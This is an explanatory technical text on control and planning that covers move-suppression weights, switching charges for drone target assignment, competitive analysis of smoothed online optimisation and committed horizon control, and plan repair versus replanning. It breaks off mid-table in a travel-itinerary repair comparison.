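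$$\alpha^2\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}\right) = \frac{2\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

The charge therefore divides the variance of the moves by $(2-\alpha)/\alpha^2$, which equals $(1+L)(1+2L)$.

| Weight $L$ | Share corrected per step | Variance of moves divided by | Steps to correct about 90% of a real change | Lag behind a target moving 1 unit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
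| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 28 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 10% | 190 | 22 | 9 |

This controller is a low-pass filter, meaning that it follows slow changes and suppresses fast ones. With $L = 3$, if the target jumps up and down at every step, the controller moves by a seventh of the target's swing. If the target takes 100 steps to complete a cycle, the controller reproduces 98% of the swing. The filter has no way to distinguish a sudden real change from noise when it first appears, so its first step closes a quarter of the gap in either case.

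### Choosing the weight

Engineers usually enter a starting weight, simulate the controller and adjust the weight until the moves and the response look acceptable. Qin and Badgwell describe a further check, in which engineers vary the gain and speed of the simulated process to see how much model error the settings can withstand. The engineers then refine the weight on the plant.

Formulas can provide a better starting point. Shridhar and Cooper (1997) derived one that uses a simple model fitted to the process: its gain, its time constant and the delay before it responds. Other methods choose the weight from the condition number, which measures how strongly a matrix calculation can magnify small errors. If $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G^{\mathsf T}G$, a condition number of $\kappa$ requires

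$$\lambda = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \kappa\,\mu_{\min}}{\kappa - 1}$$

For the two trays, charging for changes with a weight of 0.036 reduces the condition number from about 1,450 to 100. *Move suppression calculations for well conditioned MPC* gives an exact calculation of the weight because a popular approximate formula tends to set it too low. But a well-conditioned calculation can produce a controller that is too slow for its job, so the simulation is still needed.

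The weight also depends on the units. Recording a valve's opening as 50 instead of 0.5 multiplies its squared moves by 10,000. MathWorks' predictive-control software uses scale factors so that its weights have no units.

### Changes of input and changes of plan

A penalty on the size of an input can keep a controller from ever reaching its target, while a penalty on changes in the input only slows the approach. Suppose a heater needs a power of 5 to hold a room at its target temperature, and the controller minimises $(5-u)^2 + 3u^2$. It will set $u = 1.25$ at every step, and the room will stay below its target. If the controller instead minimises $(5-u)^2 + 3(u-u_{\text{prev}})^2$, where $u_{\text{prev}}$ is the power at the previous step, the power rises from zero to 1.25, then 2.19, then 2.89, and approaches 5 because the penalty shrinks to zero as the power settles.

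*On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) shows a drawback of penalising input size. Its small drones flew with an altitude error, probably because the fixed thrust meant to offset gravity was slightly wrong. Reducing the weight on input size from 900 to 100 and then 50 improved the tracking, but lowering it too far can make the optimisation too slow to finish in time.

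To penalise changes in its command, the controller has to store the last one. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) adds that command to the state and notes that no increase in the weight on input size can have the same effect. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual formulation for tracking, in which the optimiser chooses the changes in command directly.

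A planner can also charge for departing from its previous plan. It first has to shift that plan by one step so that each old action lines up with the new action for the same moment. Suppose a vehicle plans speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8. After the first step, the rest of the plan is 4, 6, 8, and the planner adds another 8 at the end. It compares two candidates:

| New plan | Squared changes of speed, starting from 2 | Squared departures from the shifted plan |
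|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8, 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 92 |

Charging for speed changes favours a smooth ride, while charging for departures from the previous plan favours a vehicle that follows its previously announced plan. If the previous plan weren't shifted forward one step before the comparison, the planner would compare 4, 6, 8, 8 with 2, 4, 6, 8 and charge 12 even though the plan hadn't changed.

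The difference matters for Howard's robot that never set off. Its penalty on changing speed made waiting attractive, so increasing that penalty would make the problem worse. The old plan was to leave now, so a penalty on deviating from that plan would get the robot moving if it exceeded the small gain from waiting.

The shifted plan is also a useful candidate. Lee gives conditions under which it still satisfies every constraint if nothing unexpected has happened. New obstacles can break those conditions. *LOONG* (2026), which presents a planner for fast drones in cluttered spaces, reports that a newly seen obstacle can send successive plans along different routes and destabilise the controller that follows them. The planner reuses the earlier trajectory to smooth the transition between plans.

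### Squared, absolute and fixed charges

The shape of the charge affects which changes the planner makes. In the one-step case with error $e$, a squared charge $Lm^2$ makes the planner move by $e/(1+L)$, however small the error. With an absolute charge $\lambda|m|$, the planner stays put if $|e| \le \lambda/2$ and otherwise stops $\lambda/2$ short of the target. With a fixed charge $F$ for any move, it stays put if $e^2 \le F$ and otherwise corrects the full error.

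| Error $e$ | Move with squared charge, $L=3$ | Move with absolute charge, $\lambda=2$ | Move with fixed charge, $F=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Squared charges also favor spreading a change over time. A single move of 8 has a squared size of 64, whereas four moves of 2 have squared sizes totaling 16. With an absolute charge, the total is 8 either way. A fixed charge is $F$ for one move and $4F$ for four, which favors making the whole change at once.

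A squared charge therefore suits a valve, which can move gradually, but not a choice between two depots. The loss from turning a robot round or restarting a job hardly depends on how much better the new choice is, so a fixed charge describes it well. For two options, a fixed charge works exactly like a margin. Competitive analysis, which compares a rule with the best plan in hindsight, addresses how large the charge should be when the future is unknown.

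Lengthening the planning window shrinks the zone of no change, even if the charge stays the same. With $F = 1$, an error of 0.5 adds 0.25 per step to the objective, which is too little to justify a correction in a one-step window. Over ten steps it would add 2.5, so the planner corrects it.

Qin and Badgwell describe a related problem in the layer that sits above the controller and picks the plant's most profitable operating point. Some products solve a linear program, whose solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. When noise or model error shifts the limits, the solution can jump from corner to corner, and the controller moves the plant to follow it. Engineers dampen this by filtering the measurements heavily or penalizing changes in the solution, but both also slow the response to real disturbances. The solution tends to jump less with a quadratic objective, because it need not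 lie at a corner.

### Drones that kept changing targets

Alighanbari (2004), in *Task Assignment Algorithms for Teams of UAVs in Dynamic Environments*, applied filtering to drones (UAVs) that choose among targets. Control researchers had generally assigned targets once and reassigned them only after a substantial change. Alighanbari wanted to reassign them every time new information arrived, so the drones could respond at once. This makes the planner a fast feedback controller, which can react to sensor noise as well as to real changes.

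Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if drone $i$ has target $j$ and 0 otherwise, $x^o_{ij}$ the same for the incumbent assignment, and $c_{ij}$ the estimated value. A planner that charges for changes maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}x_{ij} - \beta\sum_{i,j}|x_{ij}-x^o_{ij}|$$

Swapping one target for another changes two entries, so a drone swaps only if the gain exceeds $2\beta$. Kastner and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty for auctions, and Tierno and Khalak had proposed one for planning. Alighanbari objected that both penalties compared the new plan only with the previous one and did not account for noise.

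A plain penalty is no larger for the tenth reversal than for the first. Alighanbari treated the sequence of assignments as a signal to filter. A drone that alternates between targets at every replan produces the highest possible frequency, while a single lasting change contains mostly low frequencies. An ordinary low-pass filter would average the zeros and ones that represent assignments into fractions, which aren't valid assignments, so Alighanbari designed a binary filter whose output is always 0 or 1. Simulations then compared filtered and unfiltered plans.

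A simple rule of this kind is to change targets only after the same new target has ranked first in several consecutive replans. When two targets are equally good, noise causes 24.5 switches in 50 replans. Requiring three consecutive first-place rankings reduces this to about 3.4, and requiring five reduces it to 0.7. If the top-ranked target alternates at every replan, the planner never switches. The rule also delays a real change, by two replans when three rankings are required and by four when five are, however valuable the new target is.

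A planner whose objective penalizes changes to the plan can still switch to a very valuable target at once. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How took this approach in 2004 in filter-embedded task assignment. Their planner adjusts the penalties as it runs, based on how the plan has changed before. Alighanbari's *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* (2007) explains that this lets the planner reject noise at chosen frequencies.

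Making the charge depend on the plan's history can reduce switching. Suppose noise favours two targets in turn, each time by 3 points. With a constant charge of 2 per switch, the drone switches at every replan. Now suppose the charge is 4 at the first replan after a switch, then falls by 0.25 at each later replan until it is back at 2. The drone still makes its first switch immediately, but then switches only at every seventh replan. The charge works like a dwell time, except that a gain of more than 4 always overrides it.

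Bertuccelli and colleagues later replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping a target, because a bonus fitted more easily into their auction method. If each drone swaps one target for another, losing a bonus of $2\beta$ has the same effect as a penalty of $\beta$ for each changed entry. In a second simulation with two drones and three targets, the unfiltered planner first gave one drone all three targets, then only the third, then the first and second. With the bonus, the team settled on the best division of the work by the fourth step. The user had to set the size of the bonus, and Bertuccelli and colleagues were still working on adjusting it automatically.

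Alighanbari's 2007 thesis also combined the filter with robust planning, which accounts for uncertainty when choosing a target. For example, a planner could score each target at its estimated value minus one standard deviation. A target with an estimated value of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 would score 6, and one with an estimated value of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 8. The planner would pick the second target, whose score is also less likely to change much at the next reading. Alighanbari reports that the combination performed better than either method alone. Robust planning improves the choice of target, and the filter limits how often new readings overturn it.

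### How much accuracy smoothness costs

Karacelik and Holden (2026), in *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control*, simulated an oil pipeline with severe slugging, a cycle in which liquid collects at the foot of a vertical pipe and blocks the gas until the pressure blows the liquid out. Their controller penalizes changes of input and also blends each new input with the last one in proportions of 80 to 20. It reached its target in about 15 to 18 seconds without oscillating, and the root-mean-square change of input was 0.021. The blending cannot account for much of that time, because at ten steps a second even a filter that kept 80% of the old input would complete 90% of a change in about a second.

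Learned controllers for robots and aircraft give a more direct comparison, although they do not solve a planning problem at each step. *Athena-WBC* (2026) trained a controller for humanoid robots with and without penalties for jerky motion. Removing the penalties improved tracking, but the measure of change between actions rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and jerk quadrupled. Training with other smoothing terms restored part of the smoothness and kept much of the improvement in tracking, so the original penalties had reduced accuracy more than necessary.

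*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) found a similar drawback in simulated flight. A stricter smoothness requirement on the inner control loop made its commands sluggish, which was a main reason tracking became less accurate.

Slow responses are most dangerous when important new information arrives. With $L = 3$, the simple controller leaves about a third of an error uncorrected after four steps, whether the error is a small drift or an emergency. A planner can drop the charge when an event invalidates the current plan. In the drones' case, it should remove the bonus as soon as a target disappears, or the drone may keep flying to where the target was.

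### Model errors that the charge conceals

Suppose the simple controller assumes that a move of 1 shifts the output by 1, but the true shift is 2.5. Each step then changes the error to

$$e_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{2.5}{1+L}\right)e_k$$

With $L = 3$, each step reduces the error to 37.5% of its previous size, so the controller looks better than one with a correct model, which would leave 75%. If an engineer later reduces $L$ to 0.2 to speed up the response, each step multiplies the error by −1.08, and the output swings back and forth by growing amounts.

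This shows up in the prediction errors but not in the tracking record. With $L = 3$ and an error of 1, the model predicts that the next move will leave an error of 0.75, but the error measured on the plant is 0.375. Engineers should therefore check the prediction errors before reducing the charge or raising it to fix a jerky controller.

*Robust Path Tracking for Vehicles via Continuous-Time Residual Learning* gives an example of fixing the model instead. In this 2026 study, a predictive controller without a model of the disturbance acting on a vehicle kept making sudden, large steering corrections. Adding a learned model of the disturbance made the steering much smoother, although on some routes the acceleration varied slightly more. A heavier charge on steering could also have reduced the sudden corrections, but the controller would still have mispredicted the vehicle's path.

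### Hard limits with no feasible plan

A controller can forbid large moves instead of penalising them. All the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey allow hard limits on how fast an input may change. Such a limit can conflict with a limit on the output. Suppose a tank's level is 90 and must not exceed 100, and inflow suddenly exceeds outflow by 20 units per step. If the controller can increase the outflow by only 5 units at each step, the level will reach at least 105 after one step. No plan satisfies both limits, and an optimiser that treats them as absolute returns no answer. If the outflow could increase by 10 units at each step, the controller could stop the level at 100.

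Early industrial controllers had no clear way to handle such cases. Later ones can break some limits for a penalty in the objective, or rank the limits and drop the least important first. Some shut themselves off with a warning and leave the disturbance to the operator. Which limit the controller should relax depends on why the limit exists. If the valve's motor cannot move faster, the calculation can relax only the limit on the level, and the plant needs separate overflow protection. If the engineer chose the limit of 5 units to keep the valve's movements smooth, the controller should break it to keep the tank from overflowing.

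## Deciding how much a switch should count for

A fixed charge for switching works like a margin, but the planner has to set it while it is still unclear how long the better option will stay better. Suppose a job's current machine starts to cost 1 more per hour than another, and moving the job costs 10. Moving wastes 6 if the gap lasts four hours, but staying wastes about 700 if it lasts a month.

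A simple rule limits the loss without any forecast. The planner adds up the excess it has incurred, much as the humanoid robot kept a running total, and moves when the total reaches 10. If the gap closes before then, the planner has matched the best plan in hindsight. Otherwise it loses 10 in excess and 10 for the move, while the hindsight plan loses 10 by moving at once. The planner therefore never loses more than twice the hindsight optimum. With a threshold of 5, it could lose 15 when the smallest possible loss was 5, and with a threshold of 20, it could lose 30 when the smallest possible loss was 10, so either threshold can triple the loss.

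This is the rent-or-buy problem, which *Dynamic right-sizing for power-proportional data centers* (Lin, Wierman and colleagues, 2013) applies to switching off idle servers. No deterministic rule can guarantee a competitive ratio below 2, but picking the threshold at random can lower the expected ratio to about 1.58.

### Competitive ratio and regret

In the general problem, the planner sees in each round $t$ what every action would cost, chooses an action $x_t$, and pays for both the action and the move. Its total bill is

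$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( f_t(x_t) + \beta\, d(x_t, x_{t-1}) \bigr)$$

where $f_t$ gives the costs in that round, $d$ is the distance between two actions and $\beta$ is the charge per unit of distance. The competitive ratio is the highest possible ratio of this bill to that of the best hindsight plan, over every sequence of costs that could occur. The difference between the two bills is the planner's dynamic regret. Static regret instead compares the planner with the best single action kept throughout.

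The firm that kept moving its job between data centres had a dynamic regret of 5 and paid 1.21 times the optimum. It would have paid 2 less if it had moved to Y at the start and stayed there, so its static regret was 2.

A planner with good static regret has an average excess per round that shrinks towards zero. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* that no planner can guarantee both good static regret and a constant competitive ratio, even if the action is a single number and the costs are linear. They prove that the conflict remains even with perfect forecasts for a fixed number of rounds.

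A ratio also depends on costs that the choice doesn't affect. If both machines in the first example cost a further 50 an hour and the gap lasts ten hours, the planner's total cost is 520 and the hindsight plan's is 510. The planner's cost is then only 2% above the optimum, but its regret is still 10.

### When costs can change in any way

The rent-or-buy guarantee fails if the new machine can later become the expensive one. Borodin, Linial and Saks studied the general case, which they called metrical task systems. There are $n$ states, the costs in each round can be anything, and moving between two states costs the distance between them.

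Suppose a job can run in any of five data centres, and in every round an opponent adds a charge of 1 to whichever centre the job is in. The planner can either stay and pay the charge or move the job and pay 10, so after 1,000 rounds it has paid at least 1,000. The opponent's charges also total 1,000 across the five centres, so at least one centre has received no more than 200. A plan that moved the job there at the start and kept it there would have paid at most 210.

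The ratio here is nearly 5 and approaches 5 over longer runs. Borodin, Linial and Saks proved that the best ratio a deterministic planner can guarantee is $2n-1$, or 9 for five centres. Random moves lower the ratio because the opponent cannot tell where the job will be, but it still grows with $n$. Real prices do not depend on where a job is running, so these figures are far too pessimistic for most systems.

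### When costs have a known shape

Smoothed online convex optimisation gives better guarantees by restricting the costs. An action is a point in space, such as the number of servers running, and each round's cost is convex, so it has no separate local minima.

Lin and colleagues designed a lazy rule for choosing how many servers to keep on. In each round, the rule finds the cheapest plan for the rounds so far twice, first charging only for switching servers on, then only for switching them off. The numbers of servers these two plans end with are the edges of a band. If the current number is inside the band, the rule doesn't change it. Otherwise, the rule moves it to the nearest edge. This works like hysteresis with a margin that changes with the data.

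The lazy rule's total cost exceeds that of the best hindsight plan by at most twice what the hindsight plan spends on switching. The rule therefore never costs more than three times as much as the hindsight plan, and if switching makes up 10% of the hindsight plan's cost, the excess is at most 20%. Lin and colleagues tested the rule on two days of activity from Hotmail servers, with each switch costing as much as an hour of running a server. Compared with the best fixed number of servers, the hindsight plan saved 8% and the lazy rule saved 5.1%, so the lazy rule cost about 3% more than the hindsight plan.

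With more than one dimension, such as servers in several places, convexity alone doesn't stop the ratio from growing with the square root of the number of dimensions. Goel and Wierman (2019), in *An Online Algorithm for Smoothed Regression and LQR Control*, analysed Online Balanced Descent, which avoids this growth when costs curve upwards strongly enough. The method moves from the last action towards the current optimum and stops when the charge for moving reaches a set multiple of the remaining cost.

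| Assumptions about the costs | Charge for moving | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None, $n$ states | distance | $2n-1$, the best possible without randomness |
| Convex, one dimension | distance | 3 for the lazy rule; 2 is the best possible |
| Convex, rising by at least $\alpha$ per unit of distance from the optimum | distance | $3+8/\alpha$ for balanced descent |
| Curvature of at least $m$ everywhere | half the squared distance | $3+O(1/m)$ for balanced descent; $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+4/m}$ is the best possible |

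All of these guarantees assume that the planner sees the current round's costs before it chooses, but none requires a forecast of later rounds.

### How a planner with perfect forecasts can still fail

A planner that looks ahead can do worse than the simple running total. In the example where the current machine costs 1 more per hour and moving costs 10, a planner with a perfect forecast of the next eight hours compares a cost of 8 for staying with 10 for moving, so it stays. It repeats this comparison every hour and never moves. After 1,000 hours, staying has cost 1,000, while moving at the start would have cost 10. The running total would have triggered a move after ten hours because it counts past losses.

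If a planner never switches because its window is too short, committing to more of each plan does not help, since every plan is to stay. Comden, Yao and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Online Optimization in Cloud Resource Provisioning*. They point out that the problem can arise in cloud computing when keeping excess capacity for a short time costs little compared with changing it. A longer window does help, and one of eleven hours would justify the move.

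A planner can also move far too often. Chen, Comden and colleagues (2016), in *Using Predictions in Online Optimization*, construct a data centre in which this happens. In a small version, four types of job arrive in a fixed cycle, one type per round. A general server handles every type at a cost of 1. There are also four special servers with these costs:

| Server | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
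|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Special 2 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Special 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Special 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.99 |

Moving to another server costs 2, and the discount of 0.01 shrinks very slightly each round. The planner sees three rounds ahead. Suppose it is on special server 1 and job 2 arrives, with jobs 3 and 4 to follow. It has to leave server 1 before job 4. Moving to server 2 now costs $2 + 0.99 + 1 + 1 = 4.99$ over the window, and moving to the general server costs 5. Moving to a special server later earns a slightly smaller discount, so the planner moves to server 2 immediately. In the next round job 3 arrives, and the planner faces the same choice with server 3.

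It therefore moves in every round and incurs a cost of about 3 each time, while the general server would have cost 1. A forecast one round longer would have prevented this, but a larger example of the same kind exists for any window. This is why the worst-case ratio of receding-horizon control does not approach 1 as the window grows in more than one dimension, although it does in one dimension. If a switch costs as much as running a server for six rounds, Lin and colleagues' bound is 7 when the planner uses only the current round, 2 when it also forecasts the next five, and 1.5 when it forecasts the next eleven.

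*Online algorithms for geographical load balancing* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2012) proposed a remedy called averaging fixed-horizon control. It runs $w$ planners in parallel, where $w is the length of the window, and uses the average of their actions. The planners start one round apart, and each carries out its whole plan before making another. In the example, each of three planners moves once every three rounds, so the average cost is about 1.66 per round. With a window of ten rounds and a correspondingly larger example, it is about 1.2, while the cost of replanning at every step is still about 3. With perfect forecasts, the ratio is $1 + O(1/w)$ in any number of dimensions.

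Bad forecasts can reverse the ranking. In another example by Chen, Comden and colleagues, using the right server for a round costs 1, using a wrong one costs 6, and switching servers costs 0.1. The best server changes every round. Suppose each forecast is right for two rounds and wrong for the next eight. A system that replans every round uses only the correct part of each forecast, so its cost is 1.1 per round. The averaging system has eight of its ten planners on wrong servers, so its cost is about 5 per round.

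### Committed Horizon Control

Chen, Comden and colleagues therefore made the commitment length $v$ adjustable. Suppose the window $w$ is twelve hours and $v = 3$. Three planners take turns: one replans in hours 1, 4 and 7, another in hours 2, 5 and 8, and the third in hours 3, 6 and 9. Each planner starts from its own last action, plans twelve hours ahead and follows that plan for three hours. If the three plans for some hour are 40, 46 and 52 servers, the system runs the average, 46. Setting $v = 1$ gives receding-horizon control, and $v = w$ gives averaging fixed-horizon control.

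Averaging only works when actions can be mixed, so a robot choosing between two depots can't use it. But the proof bounds the average cost of the separate planners, so the same guarantee holds for the expected cost of a system that picks one planner at random at the start and follows it throughout.

If forecast errors change the cost at most in proportion to their size, the expected excess over the hindsight plan is at most

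$$\frac{2\beta D}{v} + \frac{2G}{v}\sum_{k=1}^{v}\varepsilon_k$$

per round. $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions, $G$ is the most that a forecast error of 1 can change the cost, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the typical error of a forecast $k$ rounds ahead. Longer commitment reduces the switching term. The other term is the average forecast error over the committed steps, multiplied by $2G$, and it rises if later steps are harder to forecast.

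The way errors grow with distance depends on their correlation. If each surprise affects only one round, forecasts are equally good at every distance. If every surprise has a permanent effect, as in a random walk, the error $k$ rounds ahead is $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the error one round ahead. With $\beta D = 10$ and $G = 1$, the bounds are:

| Commitment length $v$ | Same error at every distance, $\sigma = 1$ | Growing error, $\sigma = 1$ | Growing error, $\sigma = 4$ |
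|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 28 |
| 4 | 7 | 8.1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 53.9 |

When the error is the same at every distance, the planner should commit to the whole window, however large the error is. When errors accumulate, the best commitment length is 10 for $\sigma = 1$ and 4 for $\sigma = 4$. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues had similarly found that how far ahead the averaging method should look depended more on the correlation of the errors than on their variance.

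Many common forecasting methods, such as the Kalman filter, fall in between, because the effect of each surprise fades. If 90% of the effect remains from one round to the next, the bound favours committing to the whole window when $\beta D$ is at least about 2.1 times $G\sigma$, and replanning in every round when $\beta D$ is below about 0.2 times $G\sigma$.

In the middle column, the bound for a commitment of 10 rounds is less than half the bound at either extreme. Chen, Comden and colleagues also report that intermediate commitment can reduce the bound by more than 50%. They left tests on real systems to later work, so how much intermediate commitment helps in practice is still uncertain.

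Designers can measure the error curve from a log of past forecasts. Comden and colleagues did so for 1,003 virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. With their most accurate method, the average error rose 29%, from 0.650 five minutes ahead to 0.838 twenty-five minutes ahead. Forecast error for a random walk would rise 124%, so the slower rise here favours fairly long commitments over that range.

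The simulations compared receding-horizon control with balanced descent and simpler methods, but did not include intermediate commitment lengths. The best method depended on the machine and the switching cost. Replanning at every step was best for one machine when the switching cost was low and for two others when it was high.

### When a planner can ignore the cost of switching

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, prove that a planner can sometimes do well by always taking the best current action and ignoring the cost of getting there. Suppose a camera on a rail follows a moving target, and moving the camera costs 1 per metre. In each round, every metre between the camera and its best position costs at least $\alpha$. A camera that always moves to the best position then has a competitive ratio of

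$$\max\left(1, \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the camera does as well as the best plan chosen in hindsight. The penalty for being one metre off for a single round is 2, which is at least as large as the penalty for moving there and back, so moving is never a mistake, even if the target returns in the next round.

The proof extends this idea. Let $v_t$ be the best position in round $t$ and $u_t$ the position in the hindsight plan. The camera could travel from $v_{t-1}$ to $v_t$ by way of $u_{t-1}$ and $u_t$, so over the whole run

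$$\sum_t |v_t - v_{t-1}| \le \sum_t |u_t - u_{t-1}| + 2\sum_t |u_t - v_t|$$

In each round, the hindsight plan's penalty for being off target is at least $\alpha|u_t - v_t|$. If $\alpha$ is 2 or more, these penalties add up to at least the camera's extra travel. If $\alpha$ is smaller, the camera's total penalty, including travel, is at most $2/\alpha$ times the hindsight plan's.

The ratio can reach that limit, for example when $\alpha = 0.5$ and the target jumps back and forth by one metre. The camera then incurs a penalty of 1 per round by moving. Staying put would incur 0.5 every other round, or 0.25 per round on average, so the ratio is 4.

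The guarantee is weak when the options cost nearly the same. In the data-centre example, the two prices differed by as little as 1 and a move cost 3, so $\alpha = 1/3$ and the firm is guaranteed to pay at most 6 times the optimum. It paid 1.21 times the optimum, because the prices were far from the worst case. If the cost is flat near its minimum, as a squared error is, and the switching charge is proportional to distance, no positive $\alpha$ works.

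More frequent replanning also weakens the guarantee. If the camera chooses its position ten times as often, the penalty for being off target for one round is a tenth as large, while the penalty for moving stays the same. An $\alpha$ of 2 falls to 0.2, and the guaranteed ratio rises from 1 to 10.

Including the true switching cost can make a short-sighted planner worse. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the target moves one metre away for good. A planner that looks at one round at a time compares a loss of 0.5 for staying with a switching cost of 1 for moving, so it stays forever. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a planner's ratio has no upper bound if it weights the switching cost above $\alpha$, and that a weight below $\alpha$ has no effect. Their result applies to a fixed weight in a one-round calculation. A planner that keeps a running total of its losses would move after two rounds.

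For $\alpha \ge 1$, ignoring the switching cost gives the best ratio that any deterministic method can guarantee. For smaller $\alpha$, the best ratio is unknown in general, but on a line with convex costs other methods can guarantee a ratio of 2, whereas ignoring the switching cost guarantees only 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Counting the switching cost helps when both it and the cost of being away from the optimum grow with the square of the distance. If being a distance $r$ from the optimum costs at least $\lambda r^2/2$ and a move of length $r$ costs $r^2/2$, ignoring the switching cost gives a ratio of at most $1 + 4/\lambda$. If the costs are also convex, a planner that gives the switching cost the right weight can guarantee a ratio of at most $1 + 2/\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two bounds are 401 and 21, and the right weight is only 9% of the true switching cost. The weight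 is this low because a planner that looks at one round does not count the later benefits of moving.

### Estimating the cost of a switch

Engineers often tune the weight on a controller's moves by simulation, but they can measure the cost of a switch. Lin and colleagues add up the parts of that cost for a server that goes to sleep and wakes again. The energy and the delay in moving data cost as much as running the server for between a few seconds and several minutes. Wear raises the total to about an hour. Operators told the researchers they also feared that servers would not come back on, and that risk could raise the total to many hours.

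One can estimate that risk from a log. If one restart in 500 fails and each failure is as bad as losing 10 hours of running, the risk adds 1.2 minutes to the penalty for each switch. For it to add five hours, each failure would have to be as bad as losing 2,500 hours.

Lost progress is harder to measure, because systems tend to switch when things are already going badly. If a packing robot changes queues only when its queue is blocked, its output after a change reflects the blockage as well as the switch. Choosing at random whether to switch whenever two plans are nearly tied avoids this problem. Suppose the robot packs 47 items on average in the ten minutes after staying and 44 in the ten minutes after switching. Because the two queues were about equally good, the robot lost about three items by switching. The measurement window must be long enough for the robot to return to its normal speed.

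The estimate does not have to be exact. If the running-total rule uses a switching cost that is too high or too low by a factor of $r$, its worst-case ratio rises from 2 to $1 + r$. Overestimating by 50% raises it to 2.5. Leaving out wear, and so using five minutes instead of an hour, raises it to 13.

Once they have an estimate, designers can replay past data under several rules and compare the total costs. Comden and colleagues automated this with a selector that runs all the candidate methods in parallel and adds up what each would have cost. Every half day, it adds to each total the cost of moving from the current action to that method's action, then switches to the method with the lowest total. On 55 machines, its average cost was close to that of the best single method chosen in hindsight. Selecting methods this way guards against relying on one that has a good worst-case ratio but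 performs poorly on the system at hand.

Replaying works only if the planner can work out from the log what other actions would have cost, as it can from a log of prices and demand. Otherwise it has to try different actions to learn their costs, and each trial means another switch. *SCaLE* (Bhuyan, Mukherjee and Wierman, 2026) studies this problem for quadratic costs of unknown shape. Its planner experiments for a limited time, estimates the shape and then acts on the estimate. The planner's total excess cost over one that knows the shape from the start grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so running four times as long halves the average excess per round. If some changes of action have no effect on the cost, the experiments reveal less, and the bound on the excess grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds instead.

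## Repairing the current plan or making a new one

Margins and switching charges apply while the current plan would still work, but an agent has to change or abandon a broken plan. Suppose the warehouse robot plans to visit bins A B C D E F in that order, then learns that bin E is empty. It can repair the plan by going to bin G, which holds the same part, and leave the other five steps alone. It can plan again from scratch, which might also change the order of the other bins. Or it can give up on that part and come back with the other five.

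### How a planner finds the part to repair

To change only the broken part of a plan, a planner needs a record of how the steps depend on each other. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes a system that records causal links, which connect each step to the earlier action that made it possible, and a task tree, which shows how the planner divided each task into smaller ones.

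Suppose a trip to Lisbon consists of getting there, staying and sightseeing, where getting there means a flight and then a taxi. If the airline cancels the flight, the planner goes back to "getting there" and looks for another way to do it, such as a later flight or a train. If it finds none, it moves up a level and plans the whole trip again. It never alters steps the traveller has already completed. One weakness is that it discards its plans for the tasks that follow the repaired one, so the hotel could change even if the old booking was still valid.

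Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a repair method built on the LPG planner, after changing the starting situation or the goals. Tewari quotes their figures for one delivery problem, in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Replanning kept as little as 15–20% of the original plan, and repair's advantage grew with problem size. Repair could also produce a new plan faster.

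Goldman and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 700 problems, with disturbances both before and during execution. Repair again kept more of the old plan, both in their own system and in LPG, but it did not always save time. In a difficult scheduling domain, LPG repaired plans clearly faster than it replanned. In a planetary rover domain, there was almost no time to save because LPG took about 0.02 seconds either way on most problems.

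No repair method is guaranteed to be faster than making a new plan every time. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the worst cases and found no provable gain from reusing a plan. Repairing an empty plan, for example, means solving the entire planning problem, so a method that always repaired plans quickly would also plan quickly from scratch.

Nebel and Koehler also found that conservative repair can be harder than starting again. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) describes conservative repair as keeping as much of the old plan as possible. A planner may find a new plan quickly, but to show that no valid plan keeps nine of the ten old steps, it has to rule out every way of keeping nine. These results do not contradict the experiments, because most disruptions change only a few facts. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* also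 finds that, in general, adapting a plan is as hard as planning from scratch, but it cites a result that modification is easier on average when the old and new problems are similar.

### Travel plans after cancellations

Yuan and colleagues tested itineraries disrupted by unavailable flights, hotels and attractions. Five hundred had a single disruption, and 125 of these had no valid repair. Another 200 had two or three disruptions at once, and all of these could be repaired.

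They compared three methods. In the full replanner, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary. The hierarchical repairer is IPyHOPPER, one of the methods in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). It uses no language model and works its way up a task tree, much as in the Lisbon example. In the local editor, a language model adds, replaces or deletes single items. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

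| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One disruption:** success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
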